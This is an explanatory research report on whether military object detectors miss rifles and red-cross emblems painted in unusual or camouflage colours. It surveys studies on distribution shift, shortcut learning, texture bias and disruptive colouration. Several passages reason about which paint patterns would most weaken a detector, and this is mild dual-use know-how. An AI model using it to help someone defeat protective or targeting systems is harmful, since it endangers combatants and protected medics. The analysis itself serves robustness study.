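# Do object detectors fail on weapons and protective emblems in unusual or camouflage colours?

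## What is being asked, and how does an object detector work?

An object detector is a computer model that draws boxes around the objects in an image and gives each box a class, such as "rifle" or "truck", and a confidence score. Armed forces use detectors to search footage from drones and other cameras. Boshuijzen-van Burken, Baker and colleagues (2026), in *The Influence of Vision AI on Ethical Decision-Making in Military Contexts*, report that Ukraine put AI target identification on drones in 2023, and that its defence ministry's Avengers platform can identify 12,000 pieces of Russian equipment a week. Developers train a detector on example images, which show a rifle's colour as well as its shape, size and usual place in somebody's hands. But soldiers paint their rifles, and some medical units show the red cross in dark or muted colours. The question is whether a detector still finds the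 weapon or emblem when its colours differ from those in the examples.

### The Canberra poster and the pilot study

In March 2023, Molloy, Huybers and colleagues at the University of New South Wales (UNSW) in Canberra asked on a poster, *The Ethics of Vision AI on the Battlefield*, "Will AI vision technology fail if weapons are painted non-traditional colours?" They answered, "In some cases - YES". Next to this they quoted US Army instructions for painting M16 and M4 rifles, so they seem to have had in mind paint that a soldier might really apply. The rest of the poster outlines an experiment in which role players act out battlefield scenes with weapons and protected symbols in front of a camera on a disabled remote weapon system. Detection software annotates the picture, and an operator at a screen decides whether to press a firing button, which is also disabled.

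The poster gives no detector scores, sample size or list of colours. It also doesn't define "fail", which could mean that the detector draws no box around a rifle, gives it the wrong label, or loses the box for a few frames of video. The poster lists only "expected outcomes", so the group had probably not finished the experiment when it answered "YES". That answer may come from trying out the software during preparation, or from general knowledge of how such models behave. It is a direct statement about painted weapons from people who were working with a military detector, but they give no data to support it.

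*Gunning for an edge* (McLaughlin, 2023), a local news report from June 2023, almost certainly describes the same project, since the university and the funder match. The software was Athena AI, a commercial Australian product with classes for weapons, vehicles and protected symbols such as the red cross and red crescent. In a three-day exercise, the researchers recorded scenes with role players on the first day, then showed the scenes to officer cadets without AI assistance on the second and with it on the third. The report gives no detection rates and does not mention painted weapons.

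The group later wrote up the pilot as "Understanding Ethical Implications of AI Enabled Decision Support Systems on the Battlefield", a paper for a NATO research symposium in October 2024, which NATO's Science and Technology Organization (STO) published in 2025. The paper was not openly readable online in October 2026, so it is unknown whether it contains detector results. The executive summary of the proceedings, NATO STO's *Meaningful Human Control in Information Warfare*, contains none. According to Boshuijzen-van Burken and colleagues, the pilot ended with a recommendation for more rigorous and controlled experiments that take greater care over confounding variables, which are conditions that change along with the one under test. If a painted rifle appears in poorer light than a black one, for instance, nobody can tell whether the paint or the light made the difference. The same group's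 follow-up experiments of 2024 cannot supply the missing detector results, because their labels only imitated a detector's output, as Dobos, Boshuijzen-van Burken and colleagues explain in *Do AI-Enabled Decision-Support Systems Improve Ethical Choices on the Battlefield?*.

### One photograph, step by step

Suppose a checkpoint camera takes a 640 by 640 pixel photograph of a man with a rifle. The file holds three numbers for each pixel, for red, green and blue, usually on a scale from 0 to 255, or about 1.2 million numbers in all. The values for a pixel on a black rifle might be near 30, 30 and 30. If the rifle were painted sand, the values for the same pixel might be 190, 165 and 125. The paint doesn't change the rifle's outline, but it changes the detector's input at every painted pixel.

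The next step turns pixel values into features, which are measurements of patterns in the image. Boshuijzen-van Burken and colleagues introduce the idea with the line *y* = *ax* + *b*, where *a* is a weight, a number that training adjusts until the line fits the examples. In older methods, experts designed the processing before this fitting by hand. That works when the right transformation is obvious, but it works badly for tasks such as judging from raw pixels whether a person carries a weapon. A neural network also learns this earlier processing, using several layers of weights.

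The first layer of a convolutional network, a common type for images, consists of small grids of weights. A grid that spans 3 by 3 pixels and three colour channels has 27 weights. The software slides the grid across the photograph, multiplies each weight by the pixel value beneath it and adds up the products. The sum is large where the image resembles the pattern in the weights, such as an edge between dark and light or a patch of one colour. Later layers combine these sums into responses to larger patterns, such as a straight barrel or a hand around a grip. The patterns come from training, not from an engineer's choices. During training, a program compares the detector's output with boxes that people drew on the example images, and adjusts the weights a little at a time to reduce the error. The weights can come to depend on anything in the images that helps reduce the error, including colour.

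The detector uses the features to compute candidate boxes. Many detectors in the YOLO ("you only look once") family do this at fixed positions on several grids laid over the image. With grids of 80 by 80, 40 by 40 and 20 by 20 positions, one photograph yields 8,400 candidates, nearly all of them on bare ground, sky or wall. Other designs first select regions that may contain an object, then classify those regions. Both designs give each candidate a score for each class, typically between 0 and 1. The box around the rifle might score 0.72 for "rifle" and 0.11 for "camera". An ordinary detector has a fixed list of classes, so it cannot label a red cross if its developers included no class for one.

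Several candidate boxes usually cover the same rifle. In many detectors, a further step keeps the box with the highest score and deletes the others that overlap it heavily. Finally, the software discards every box that scores below the confidence threshold and shows the operator only those that remain.

With a threshold of 0.5, a coat of paint that lowers the rifle's score from 0.72 to 0.55 has no visible effect, but if the score falls to 0.48, the box disappears. Even if the score changes gradually, an operator would see a detector that works on one rifle and fails on the next. The score also shouldn't be read as a plain probability. When a detector gives scores of 0.9, it may be right much less often than nine times in ten, particularly on images unlike those in its training set.

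### Counting hits and misses

To measure accuracy, testers need images on which people have marked the correct boxes, and a rule for when a predicted box counts as a hit. Usually, the predicted box must have the right class and overlap a marked box enough. Testers compute the overlap as the area the two boxes share divided by the total area they cover together (the "intersection over union"), and often require at least 0.5.

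The correct box around a rifle might be 100 pixels wide and 20 high. If the detector predicts a box of the same size but 20 pixels too far to the right, the two boxes share 1,600 pixels and together cover 2,400. The overlap is 0.67, which counts as a hit. If the predicted box is instead 10 pixels too low, the boxes share 1,000 pixels and together cover 3,000, so the overlap is 0.33 and the rifle counts as missed. Because a small shift across the narrow side of a long, thin object reduces the overlap this much, some of the rifles a test counts as missed may have been detected with a slightly misplaced box.

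Suppose a test set contains five rifles and the detector returns six boxes labelled "rifle". The table ranks the boxes by score. At each row, precision is the share of boxes down to that row that are correct, and recall is the share of the five rifles found by then.

| Score | What is in the box | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | rifle | 1/1 | 1/5 |
| 0.90 | rifle | 2/2 | 2/5 |
| 0.80 | tripod | 2/3 | 2/5 |
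| 0.70 | rifle | 3/4 | 3/5 |
| 0.45 | branch | 3/5 | 3/5 |
| 0.30 | rifle | 4/6 | 4/5 |

At a threshold of 0.5, four boxes remain, and the detector has a precision of 75% and a recall of 60%. At 0.25, all six remain. The two added boxes are around the fourth rifle and the branch, so recall rises to 80% and precision drops to 67%. The fifth rifle has no box at any threshold.

Average precision (AP) summarises the whole table in one number. To calculate the simplest version, testers add the precision at each row where the detector finds a new rifle (1, 1, 0.75 and 0.67), count zero for the rifle it misses, and divide by five, which gives 0.68. Mean average precision (mAP) is the mean of AP over all classes. Benchmarks differ in the details, and some also average over several overlap requirements, so two AP figures are comparable only if testers calculated them the same way.

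Paint can change one of these measures without changing another. If paint lowers the score of the third rifle in the table from 0.70 to 0.48, the rifle still ranks above the branch, so the order of the boxes is the same and AP stays at 0.68. But recall at a threshold of 0.5 falls from 60% to 40%. A researcher who reports only AP would miss this loss, though an operator would notice it at once. Recall at a single threshold can also mislead, because it can make a detector look ineffective when a lower threshold would recover most of the rifles. mAP can hide a large loss in one class. In a detector with 20 classes, a fall of 0.40 in the AP for rifles lowers mAP by only 0.02.

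### Unusual colours, camouflage and computed patterns

The poster's phrase "non-traditional colours" is loose. A colour is unusual for a detector if it is rare on that object in the training images, whether or not it hides the object. A sky-blue rifle would very likely qualify, and a sand-coloured one might too if the training images show mostly black rifles. Ordinary camouflage is paint or fabric designed to blend an object into its surroundings, mainly to hide it from human observers and military sensors. An adversarial pattern is a surface pattern computed to make a particular model err. It need not resemble the background and may be conspicuous to a person.

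A practical way to tell unusual colours, camouflage and adversarial patterns apart is to ask what would remove each one's effect. Sky blue is no longer an unusual colour for a rifle once the model has been retrained on enough images of sky-blue rifles. Camouflage depends on the background, since a sand-coloured rifle that blends into a dune stands out against a hedge. An adversarial pattern is designed for a particular model and may have little effect on a different one. Boshuijzen-van Burken and colleagues draw part of this distinction in their list of weaknesses in deep learning. They classify the mismatch between training data and real scenes, which can quickly degrade performance, under "robustness". They classify deliberate manipulation, such as small stickers that lead self-driving cars to misidentify stop signs, under "security".

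The same coat of paint can cause two of these problems at once. If a detector misses a sand-coloured rifle in the desert, the colour may have been unfamiliar, or the rifle may have had too little contrast with the sand for its edges to register. Testing the detector on a photograph of the same rifle in front of the hedge would help distinguish these explanations, because the rifle would be the same colour but no longer concealed. The poster combines the two problems by asking about non-traditional colours and quoting a passage about camouflage paint.

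### What each error costs

A detector can miss a weapon and draw no box, or it can find the weapon and give it the wrong class. In the count above, a rifle labelled "camera" is both a missed rifle and a false positive for cameras. A detector can also raise a false alarm by labelling another object as a weapon. Boshuijzen-van Burken told McLaughlin that soldiers will have to deal with a system that labels something a gun when it "might actually be a camera with a big lens". A detector can miss a protective emblem even when it detects the object that carries it. For example, it may draw a correct box around an ambulance and correctly label it "vehicle" with a high score, without indicating the red cross on its side.

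A missed weapon mostly endangers the soldiers who rely on the detector, because they lose a warning, while a missed emblem endangers medics and their patients. Boshuijzen-van Burken and colleagues describe the principle of distinction, which is central to the law of armed conflict, as permitting soldiers to target enemy combatants and military capabilities but forbidding them to target non-combatants intentionally. Medical personnel and vehicles are protected with or without the emblem, which makes that protection visible. If the detector fails to label the emblem, the operator's duty is unchanged, but the screen no longer shows one of the best reasons to hold fire.

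The same authors use the term "omission error" for when a system gives no indication and its user therefore fails to act. The user fails to shoot or take cover when the system misses a weapon, and fails to stop when it misses an emblem, which may lead to an attack on an ambulance.

These differences affect where a developer should set the threshold. With a lower threshold for weapons, the detector finds more of them but also mistakes more cameras for guns, which puts civilians and journalists at risk. A lower threshold for emblems produces more false emblems, which mainly cause attacks on lawful targets to be delayed or abandoned. For the people whom the law protects, the dangerous errors are false positives in the weapon class and misses in the emblem class, so a test of recoloured objects has to report the two classes separately.

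## How can a change of colour change a detector's answer?

Repainting a rifle can lower its detection score, depending on the features the detector learned to use and on the background. The detector may have learned to treat the usual colour as evidence of a rifle, or it may rely more on surface pattern than on shape. The new paint may also weaken the edges between the rifle and its background or, if applied in patches, add edges that are not part of the outline. Most experiments on these four mechanisms tested classifiers, which give a whole image one label and draw no boxes. The images mostly showed animals, digits, simple shapes or everyday objects, so applying the results to painted rifles is an inference.

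### Distribution shift

Let *x* be an image and *y* its correct labels, meaning the boxes and classes that a careful person would mark. Suppose training images occur with probability *p*(*x*) and images in use with a different probability *q*(*x*). Following the definition in *Robust Covariate Shift Prediction with General Losses and Feature Views* (2017), the two situations are:

Training: *p*(*x*, *y*) = *p*(*x*) · *p*(*y* | *x*)

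Use: *q*(*x*, *y*) = *q*(*x*) · *p*(*y* | *x*)

The last term is the same in both lines, because a given image has the same correct labels wherever it appears. Only the mix of images differs. Statisticians call this covariate shift, a form of distribution shift, which is any difference between the images in training and those in use. The textbook *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021) gives the example of a model that learns to distinguish cats from dogs in photographs and is then used on cartoons. Repainted rifles fit the definition well, since a sand-coloured rifle is still a rifle. Recoloured emblems fit it less well, because colour is part of what defines an emblem. Swapping the colours of a red cross on white gives the Swiss flag, so the correct label changes too.

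Accuracy can fall even when no correct answer has changed, because training reduces the average error over the training images, in which each kind of image counts in proportion to *p*(*x*). Suppose that 990 of 1,000 training rifles are black and 10 are sand-coloured. A detector that finds every black rifle and misses every sand-coloured one has a recall of 99%, and training can reduce its error only slightly further. In a unit where 60% of the rifles are sand-coloured, the same detector has a recall of 40%. *Shift Happens* (2021) states that this cannot occur if the classifier is Bayes-optimal, which means that it gives the best possible answer for every input. No practical detector meets that condition. But a shift doesn't always reduce accuracy. A detector trained on black rifles may work just as well on sand-coloured ones if it uses features that paint doesn't change.

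### Colour as a learned cue

If nearly all rifles in the training images are black and most other long, thin objects are not, darkness helps to separate the classes. *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024) distinguishes two origins for such correlations. Some exist in the world, as when an army issues black rifles. Others come from how people gathered the images, for instance if a developer took most of them from manufacturers' catalogues. A correlation becomes a "shortcut" when the model bases its decisions on it instead of on the relevant features.

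*Automatic Handgun Detection Alarm in Videos Using Deep Learning* (2017) describes a pistol classifier that had learned to use background colour as a shortcut. Most of its false alarms came from treating a white background as part of the pistol, because most of the training pictures showed pistols against white.

Such a training set does not show which cue the developers intended the model to use. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (2020) illustrates this with a network trained to distinguish stars from moons. Shape and position both gave the right answer on every training image, and the network learned to use position.

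Scimeca, Oh and colleagues (2021), in *Which Shortcut Cues Will DNNs Choose?*, tested which cue a network picks up when several work equally well. Their images showed simple coloured shapes on a black background. In the training set, colour, shape, size and orientation always varied together, so any one of them could predict the class. They then tested the networks on images where the cues conflicted, such as an object with the colour of one class and the shape of another. All three types of network followed colour nearly every time. For a simple feed-forward network and a vision transformer (a network that divides an image into patches and computes how strongly each patch should influence the others), accuracy on the remaining cues was about 33%, which is chance level with three classes. A small convolutional network picked up a little of the other cues. Scimeca and colleagues explain the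 preference for colour by the simplicity of a colour rule, which has a short description. Many more settings of the weights produce simple rules than complicated ones, so training is more likely to end at a simple one.

*Deciphering Shortcut Learning from an Evolutionary Game Theory Perspective* (2026) offers a different account, in which networks learn early in training to rely on the features that vary most across the raw data. It used two groups of handwritten digits, with 90% of one group coloured red and 90% of the other green. Colour alone accounted for about 25% of the variance in the pixel values. But a rifle may cover less than 1% of a photograph, and its paint then accounts for hardly any of the variance. If this account is right, a detector would be more likely to use sand, sky or foliage as a shortcut than the weapon's colour.

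A detector also depends less on colour if colour is sometimes misleading during training. *Feature selection of neural networks is skewed towards the less abstract cue* (2019) found that a network relied more on a simple cue than on a more abstract one when both were reliable, but used the abstract cue too once the simple one was misleading in some training images. Including even a modest number of green and tan rifles in a training set might therefore make a detector noticeably less dependent on colour than one trained only on black rifles.

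A colour can cause errors just by being rare in the training data, even if it has no link to a class. *Understanding the Failure Modes of Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (2020) describes a test in which images of cats and dogs had a bluish or greenish tint. The tint was unrelated to the animal, but only about 20 training images were greenish, and the classifier failed on greenish images. The paper traces the failure to a correlation in one particular weighted combination of the pixel values, which no viewer could see. Inspecting a training set by eye might therefore not reveal which colours a model will handle badly.

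Early evidence suggested that networks depend a great deal on colour in ordinary photographs. *Understanding trained CNNs by indexing neuron selectivity* (2017) found units that respond to particular colours in every layer of a convolutional network, with the most in the early layers. When the same network received photographs in greyscale, its error rate rose from 27.5% to 51.1%. The photographs came from ImageNet, a collection with 1,000 classes, many of them closely related animals that colour helps to tell apart.

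The loss is much smaller with broader categories. *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture* (Burgert, Stoll and colleagues, 2025) used 16 categories, such as "car" and "knife". In greyscale, a standard convolutional network with basic training, ResNet-50, kept 92% of its original accuracy. MobileNetV3, a small network for phones, kept 86%, and people kept practically all of theirs. *Revisiting Shape and Texture Reliance with Category-Separability-Calibrated Suppression* (Jiang, Luo and colleagues, 2026) used a similar set of images and found that five convolutional networks kept 91% on average and five vision transformers kept 96%. Burgert and colleagues chose mostly images that a ResNet-50 classified with high confidence, so harder images might lose more. Burgert and colleagues also found notable losses in greyscale for networks trained on aerial and satellite pictures. That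 could matter for drones, although many of the classes were types of land, such as fields and residential areas.

These figures probably understate the effect of paint. Removing colour only takes away one piece of evidence, while paint can also add evidence for something else. A pink rifle, for example, may resemble the toys in the training set. Greyscale conversion also hardly changes a black rifle, because its red, green and blue values are already nearly equal, whereas sand paint changes its brightness as well as its hue.

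People have less of this problem with manufactured objects. *Assessing The Importance Of Colours For CNNs In Object Recognition* (2020) cites an experiment by Tanaka and Presnell in which colour helped people recognise things like fruit but had little effect for things like aeroplanes. Some newer models can distinguish an object's usual colour from its colour in an image. *Vision-Default, Prior-Override* (2026) tested vision-language models, which answer written questions about images, on recoloured objects. Shown a blue strawberry, a model could report both that it was blue and that strawberries are usually red. But the question already named the strawberry, and the analysis covered only cases in which the model answered both questions correctly, so this is not evidence that the models would have recognised the object unaided.

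### From a lost cue to a missing box

A short calculation with invented numbers shows how a lost colour cue can remove a box from the screen. Many detectors first compute an unbounded number *z* for each box and class and then convert it to a score between 0 and 1:

score = 1 / (1 + *e*^(−*z*))

The number *z* is the log-odds of the score, the natural logarithm of score / (1 − score). For a black rifle with a score of 0.90, the odds are 0.90 / 0.10 = 9, and the log-odds are about 2.2. Suppose that black paint contributes 3.0 to this total and tan paint contributes nothing. Repainting the rifle tan then lowers the log-odds to −0.8 and the score to 0.31. With a confidence threshold of 0.5, the software discards the box.

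The same loss can also be harmless. A large, sharp rifle with a score of 0.99 has log-odds of 4.6. After losing 3.0 it still scores 0.83, and the operator sees no difference. So if colour matters at all, it should matter most for rifles that are distant, blurred or half hidden, whose scores were already low. Subtracting a fixed amount is a simplification, because in a network with many layers the contribution of colour depends on the other features present. A detector may rely heavily on colour for a small, blurred object and hardly at all for one whose shape is clear.

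### Texture bias

Texture bias is a model's tendency to classify by surface pattern where people would use shape. The best-known evidence for it, now mainly of historical interest but still an influence on the debate, comes from *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture* (Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues, 2018). The researchers started with 160 photographs of objects and 48 of textures. They used style transfer, which redraws one image with the surface patterns of another, to make 1,280 images in which shape and texture conflicted, such as a cat with an elephant's skin. People saw each image for 300 milliseconds and then picked one of 16 categories, and four convolutional networks classified the same images.

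Among the answers that matched either cue, people chose the shape 95.9% of the time. ResNet-50 did so 22.1% of the time, and the other three networks between 17.2% and 42.9%. But the networks recognised greyscale versions of the original objects about as well as the colour versions, so hue alone did not cause their errors.

Later work has found several faults in the test. Burgert and colleagues point out that style transfer carries over colour and small pieces of shape along with texture. It also covers the background as well as the object, so the texture takes up far more of the picture. *Visual Anagrams Reveal Hidden Differences in Holistic Shape Processing Across Vision Models* (2025) reports that removing the texture from the background moved the scores of ordinary networks towards shape by about as much as special training had moved them on the original images.

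Many of the images are also hard to recognise. In *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) let networks choose among all their labels, where the original test had considered only 16 categories. The networks named the shape correctly in 4% of cases and the texture in 21%. With clearer images and a different measure, ResNet-50's texture preference was 0.49, where 0.5 means no preference. On the older images it had been 0.77.

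Researchers have also studied the question by damaging one cue at a time. When Burgert and colleagues smoothed away fine texture, a ResNet-50 with basic training kept 80% of its accuracy. It kept 83% when they cut the image into a 3 by 3 grid and shuffled the squares, which destroys the overall shape. With a 6 by 6 grid, which also breaks up the parts of an object, it kept only 28%, while people kept 76%. They concluded that such networks depend mainly on local shape. Jiang and colleagues objected that comparing a blur with a shuffle requires knowing how much useful information each one destroys. They estimated that damage separately, using simple image features outside the networks, and replaced shuffling with a smooth distortion. At equal estimated damage, all five of their convolutional networks lost more accuracy from blurring than from distortion, which again suggests that they depend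 more on texture than on shape.

The result therefore depends on how one defines and removes texture. This disagreement matters less for painted weapons, because on either account these networks depend heavily on small-scale patterns. A plain coat of paint may cover wood grain or the shine of metal, but it leaves most of these patterns in place, including the line of a magazine or the slots in a handguard. Paint in several colours adds new small-scale patterns across the whole surface. If detectors rely on texture or local shape, a patterned rifle should be harder to detect than a plain one of the same average colour.

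Newer types of model seem to depend less on texture, though not consistently. *Shape Bias and Robustness Evaluation via Cue Decomposition* (2025), a study of 43 models, agrees with earlier findings that vision transformers favour shape more than standard convolutional networks do, and that vision-language models favour it more than their image-processing components do. Burgert and colleagues found no such gap between a basic vision transformer and a ResNet-50 with up-to-date training, which suggests training matters at least as much as architecture.

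In *Can We Talk Models Into Seeing the World Differently?* (2024), Gavrikov, Lukasik and colleagues gave the older conflict images to vision-language models as multiple-choice questions. The models chose shape in 53% to 74% of the answers that matched either cue, compared with 22% for ResNet-50 and 96% for people. One model's figure ranged from 49% to 72% depending on how the question was worded. But when Gavrikov and colleagues compared individual models with their own image-processing parts, most of the differences were small, and some models chose shape less often than those parts did. In 2026 Kim and colleagues found a consistent preference for shape in two families of large pretrained models, OpenCLIP and DINOv2. In a smaller experiment in *Language Guidance for Supervised Vision Training* (2026), networks guided by language during training also relied less on texture than standard ones.

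Nearly all of this evidence concerns classification, but Geirhos and colleagues also ran one test on detection, using everyday objects. They retrained ResNet-50 on photographs redrawn in the styles of paintings, which raised its share of shape answers from 22% to 81%. A detector built on that network reached a mean average precision of 70.6%, practically the same as the 70.7% for the ordinary version, so a stronger shape bias was evidently not enough by itself to improve detection. Detectors did better only when the network had also trained on normal photographs, reaching up to 75.1%.

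### Edges that fade into the background

Paint that resembles the background can hide a rifle even from a detector that does not use the rifle's colour, because the network has to compute shape from differences between neighbouring pixels. As an example, again with illustrative numbers, a 3 by 3 grid of weights has −1 in each cell of the left column, 0 in the middle and +1 on the right, and is applied to brightness only. A black rifle of brightness 30 lies against a uniform of brightness 110. Where the grid straddles the border between them, with the rifle on the left, each row gives 110 − 30 = 80, and the three rows total 240. If the soldier paints the rifle to a brightness of 100, each row gives 10, and the total falls to 30.

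Folds in the uniform can produce stronger edges than the outline of the rifle. If the brightness changes by 15 across a fold in the cloth but only by 10 at the rifle's outline, the fold produces the stronger response. An edge of 10 is still visible in a clean image, and a network could in principle amplify it, but doing so would amplify the folds too. Later layers then receive a faint, broken outline among stronger lines unrelated to the weapon.

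A colour camera records red, green and blue channels, so paint hides an outline only if it matches the background in all three. For example, a red rifle with red, green and blue values of 200, 60 and 60 has almost the same brightness as a hedge with values of 60, 135 and 40, about 102 on a common weighting. The edge between them nearly vanishes in greyscale, but their red values still differ by 140.

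A detector can also fail when only part of an object's outline fades into the background. Suppose the correct box around a rifle is 100 pixels wide and the front of the barrel blends into the sand. A detector that responds only to the rear 45 pixels draws a box that covers 45% of the correct one. This is below the usual 50% overlap requirement, so the rifle counts as missed.

A network can fail to recognise an object even when its outline is strong. When Geirhos and colleagues turned objects into solid black shapes on a white background, which gives the greatest possible contrast, the networks they tested recognised far fewer of them than people did. The networks evidently also used detail inside the outline.

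### Patches that create false edges

Patches of contrasting colour can make an object's shape harder to recognise even when much of the object stands out from its background. Biologists call this disruptive colouration. *Camouflage Using Surface Disruption* uses the term for markings that break up an animal's outline or surface, partly by creating prominent false edges that distract from its real shape.

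*An overview of GabRat edge disruption and its new extensions* explains why the same markings can hide an object's outline against one background but not another. Its example is a blue object with black patches at its margin. On a white background, the blue contrasts more with the background than with the patches, so the outline is easy to follow. On a green background, the blue contrasts more with the patches, and the strongest edges lie inside the object.

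Suppose the soldier paints the rifle from the earlier calculation in patches with a brightness of 30 and 100 and holds it against the uniform, which has a brightness of 110. The edge is 70 between a dark patch and a light one, 80 between a dark patch and the uniform, and only 10 between a light patch and the uniform. The network receives strong edges all around each dark patch and almost none along the rest of the rifle, so the image contains several dark blobs instead of one long object.

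The effect should be greatest when the dark patches also match something in the scene, such as the shadows of a hedge. *Edge-Enhanced Disruptive Camouflage Impairs Shape Discrimination* describes this as differential blending, in which each patch looks more like the adjacent background than like its neighbour on the object, so the viewer groups it with the background. Some animals have patches with an extra light or dark border. *Camouflage using three-dimensional surface disruption* discusses computer models of edge detection in which such borders produce an excessive response, which may cause a viewer to pick out the pattern instead of the animal. In *Edge enhancement improves disruptive camouflage by emphasising false edges*, Egan, Sharman and colleagues (2016) had people search for targets on a very large display and found that the borders made targets harder to find, even on backgrounds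 with no obvious match.

These explanations concern animal and human vision, and it is uncertain how far they apply to a detector. Early layers of a convolutional network compute something like edges, but the network may not group them as a person would. *Disruptive Colouration and Perceptual Grouping* proposes that disruptive colours also act at a later stage, where the viewer separates objects from background. People and networks are likely to differ most at this stage.

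King, Aminoff and Leeds (2026), in *Impact of color in computer and human-based object recognition under occlusion*, come closest to testing this on models. They drew horizontal bars across the objects in 80 photographs, interrupting the outline in several places. The bars were black, a colour from the object or a colour from the surrounding scene. In a rapid matching task, 165 people were right 93.0% of the time without bars, 87.4% with black bars and 85.5% with bars in scene colours. Most of the vision transformers showed a similar pattern, but the older convolutional networks lost the most accuracy with black bars. One possible reason is that black bars add strong edges, while these networks process bars in scene colours as part of the usual surroundings.

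Black and scene-coloured bars differ only slightly in their effect on people, and a bar hides part of an object, whereas paint only recolours it. Even so, the reversal suggests that a pattern which confuses people may not confuse every detector, and that a pattern which looks crude to people may still impair one.

### Telling the mechanisms apart

The table sets out what four rifles would test, on the assumption that the detector's training images show mostly black ones.

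| Rifle and setting | Unusual colour | Weak outline | False edges |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bright pink, on a green field | yes | no | no |
| Tan, on sand | yes | yes | no |
| Black, in deep shade | no | yes | no |
| Tan and black patches, on sand | in part | along the tan patches | yes |

If a detector finds a black rifle on the green field but misses the pink one in the same position, the most likely cause is the learned colour cue, since lost contrast cannot be the reason. Either cause could explain a miss on the tan rifle on sand. The black rifle in shade helps tell them apart because its colour is familiar and only its outline is weak. A detector that misses both this rifle and the tan one but finds the pink one probably has trouble with contrast and would gain little from training on more paint colours.

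Texture is harder to isolate, because any pattern bold enough to change the texture also adds edges. A fine speckle in two shades of black would come fairly close to isolating it, since it changes the surface without creating large patches. The size of the loss can't be predicted from any of these mechanisms, so real detectors have to be tested on recoloured objects to find out whether they miss objects in unusual colours.

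### Why the score may not fall at all

A change of colour can have little effect on a detector that relies on shape and context. If colour contributed only 0.5 to the log-odds of the earlier rifle with a score of 0.90, and the outline, magazine and sights supplied the rest, repainting the rifle would lower the log-odds from 2.2 to 1.7 and the score to 0.85, a drop no operator would notice. A detector trained on images of black rifles can still rely on shape, because many other things are black, including cameras, umbrellas and tripods, and a detector that has to tell these apart from rifles cannot do it by colour alone.

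Some current models compute shape in a way that survives recolouring. *Shape-based Figure-Ground Organization in Vision Transformers* (2026) tested whether a small add-on model could use a transformer's features to separate objects from background in an image. The researchers then filled every region of the image with a random texture or colour. The add-on worked about as well as before for many transformers, but substantially worse for most of those trained to recognise objects. Random fills usually leave a visible border between neighbouring regions, so the result is relevant to unusual colours but much less so to paint that matches the background.

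Context gives a detector evidence that painting the weapon does not change. *Handgun detection using combined human pose and weapon appearance* (2020) compared a detector that used only the gun's appearance with one that also used the body pose of the person holding it. Adding pose raised average precision by about 5%, and the combined version found the most handguns of all the methods compared. It also produced more false positives than the version without pose, perhaps because people hold other objects the way they hold guns. Pose also cannot help a detector find a painted weapon that nobody is holding.

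## Do detectors miss guns and other objects in unusual colours?

A change of colour can make a vision model misidentify an object that people still recognise easily. In published tests, models lost anywhere from one or two percentage points of accuracy to almost all of it, depending on the model and the size of the colour change. Most of these tests changed the colour of every pixel in an image and gave it to a classifier, so they poorly represent a painted rifle in an ordinary scene. Two studies of object detectors come closer because they changed the colour of a single car. The evidence for guns is indirect. Two detailed evaluations of gun detectors measured the effects of darkness, noise, distance and cover, but neither varied the colour of the guns.

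### Recolouring a whole image

According to *Impact of Light and Shadow on Robustness of Deep Neural Networks* (2023), Dosovitskiy and Brox were the first to show that networks classify an object less accurately when its colour differs from the training data. Many later experiments altered the whole image, which needs only a formula. Recolouring one object also requires marking which pixels belong to it.

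In *Semantic Adversarial Examples*, Hosseini and Poovendran (2018) described each pixel by its hue (its position on the colour wheel), its saturation (how vivid it is) and its value (the largest of its red, green and blue numbers). They shifted every pixel's hue by one amount and its saturation by another, and left its value unchanged. Suppose a photo shows a soldier holding a sand-coloured rifle, and one of the rifle's pixels has red, green and blue values of 190, 165 and 125. Shifting the hue a third of the way round the colour wheel changes them to 125, 190 and 165, a pale green, and the hues of the sky and the soldier's hands shift by the same angle.

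The experiment used VGG16, a convolutional network, to classify images from CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes, including aeroplanes, cars, ships and trucks. The network classified 93.6% of unaltered test images correctly. A program then tried up to 1,000 random colour shifts on each image, stopping at the first one that changed the network's classification. Accuracy fell to 5.7%.

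That figure is a worst case. For nearly every image, at least one of 1,000 recolourings fooled the network. A soldier painting a weapon chooses one colour and doesn't test it against the detector first, so the first attempt on each image is a better guide. That attempt shifted only the hue, by a random amount, and fooled the network on just over 14% of images. Different tints could also make the network assign a typical image to about three different wrong classes. If a gun detector behaved the same way, it might label a rifle as a camera in one colour and an umbrella in another.

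Hue shifts have almost no effect on a black gun. A pixel with RGB values of 30, 30 and 30 has no hue to shift, and even at full saturation its largest value is 30, so it stays nearly black. Sand paint raises that value to 190. The experiment therefore gives some evidence about a tan rifle recoloured green, but little about a black rifle painted tan.

*Impact of Colour on Robustness of Deep Neural Networks* (De and Pedersen, 2021) tested a wider range of changes on 49,101 ImageNet photographs. These tests also used classifiers and altered the whole image. The table gives the percentage of correct answers for three networks. AlexNet dates from 2012, and the EfficientNet-B7 shown is the version that did best on the original photographs.

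| Change to the whole image | AlexNet | ResNet | EfficientNet-B7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 56.7 | 78.3 | 86.8 |
| Only 64 different colours | 54.7 | 76.5 | 85.0 |
| Narrow range of colours, as in newsprint | 38.4 | 71.6 | 83.5 |
| Greyscale | 32.6 | 67.4 | 80.9 |
| Red channel only | 4.4 | 43.3 | 74.9 |
| Blue channel only | 0.9 | 18.6 | 63.2 |

The more accurate networks lost less accuracy when the colours changed. In greyscale, ResNet's accuracy fell by 10.9 percentage points and EfficientNet-B7's by 5.9. In the newsprint colours, which are perhaps the closest to muted paint, the falls were 6.7 and 3.3 points. Better training and larger networks evidently reduced the dependence on colour, though not reliably. Another version of EfficientNet-B7, trained on images altered to mislead it, scored 85.0% on the original images but only 48.7% on the blue ones.

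The wrong answers help explain the losses. The networks classified most of the blue images as underwater subjects, such as jellyfish, or as night scenes. When De and Pedersen gave every pixel a red hue, the networks tended to choose meat markets, pomegranates and red wine. In these cases the new colour both removed a familiar cue and added evidence for the wrong class.

These figures probably overstate the effect of unusual paint in two ways. Turning the whole image blue makes the surroundings suggest water too, whereas a blue rifle on a dusty road still has ordinary surroundings. The researchers also made the images blue by setting the red and green channels to zero, which removed two thirds of the data. A sand-coloured pixel becomes RGB (0, 0, 125), and a pure red one becomes black. However, whole-image tests may also understate the effect, because a moderate tint changes an object and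 its background together and preserves most of the contrast between them. Paint on the object alone can remove that contrast.

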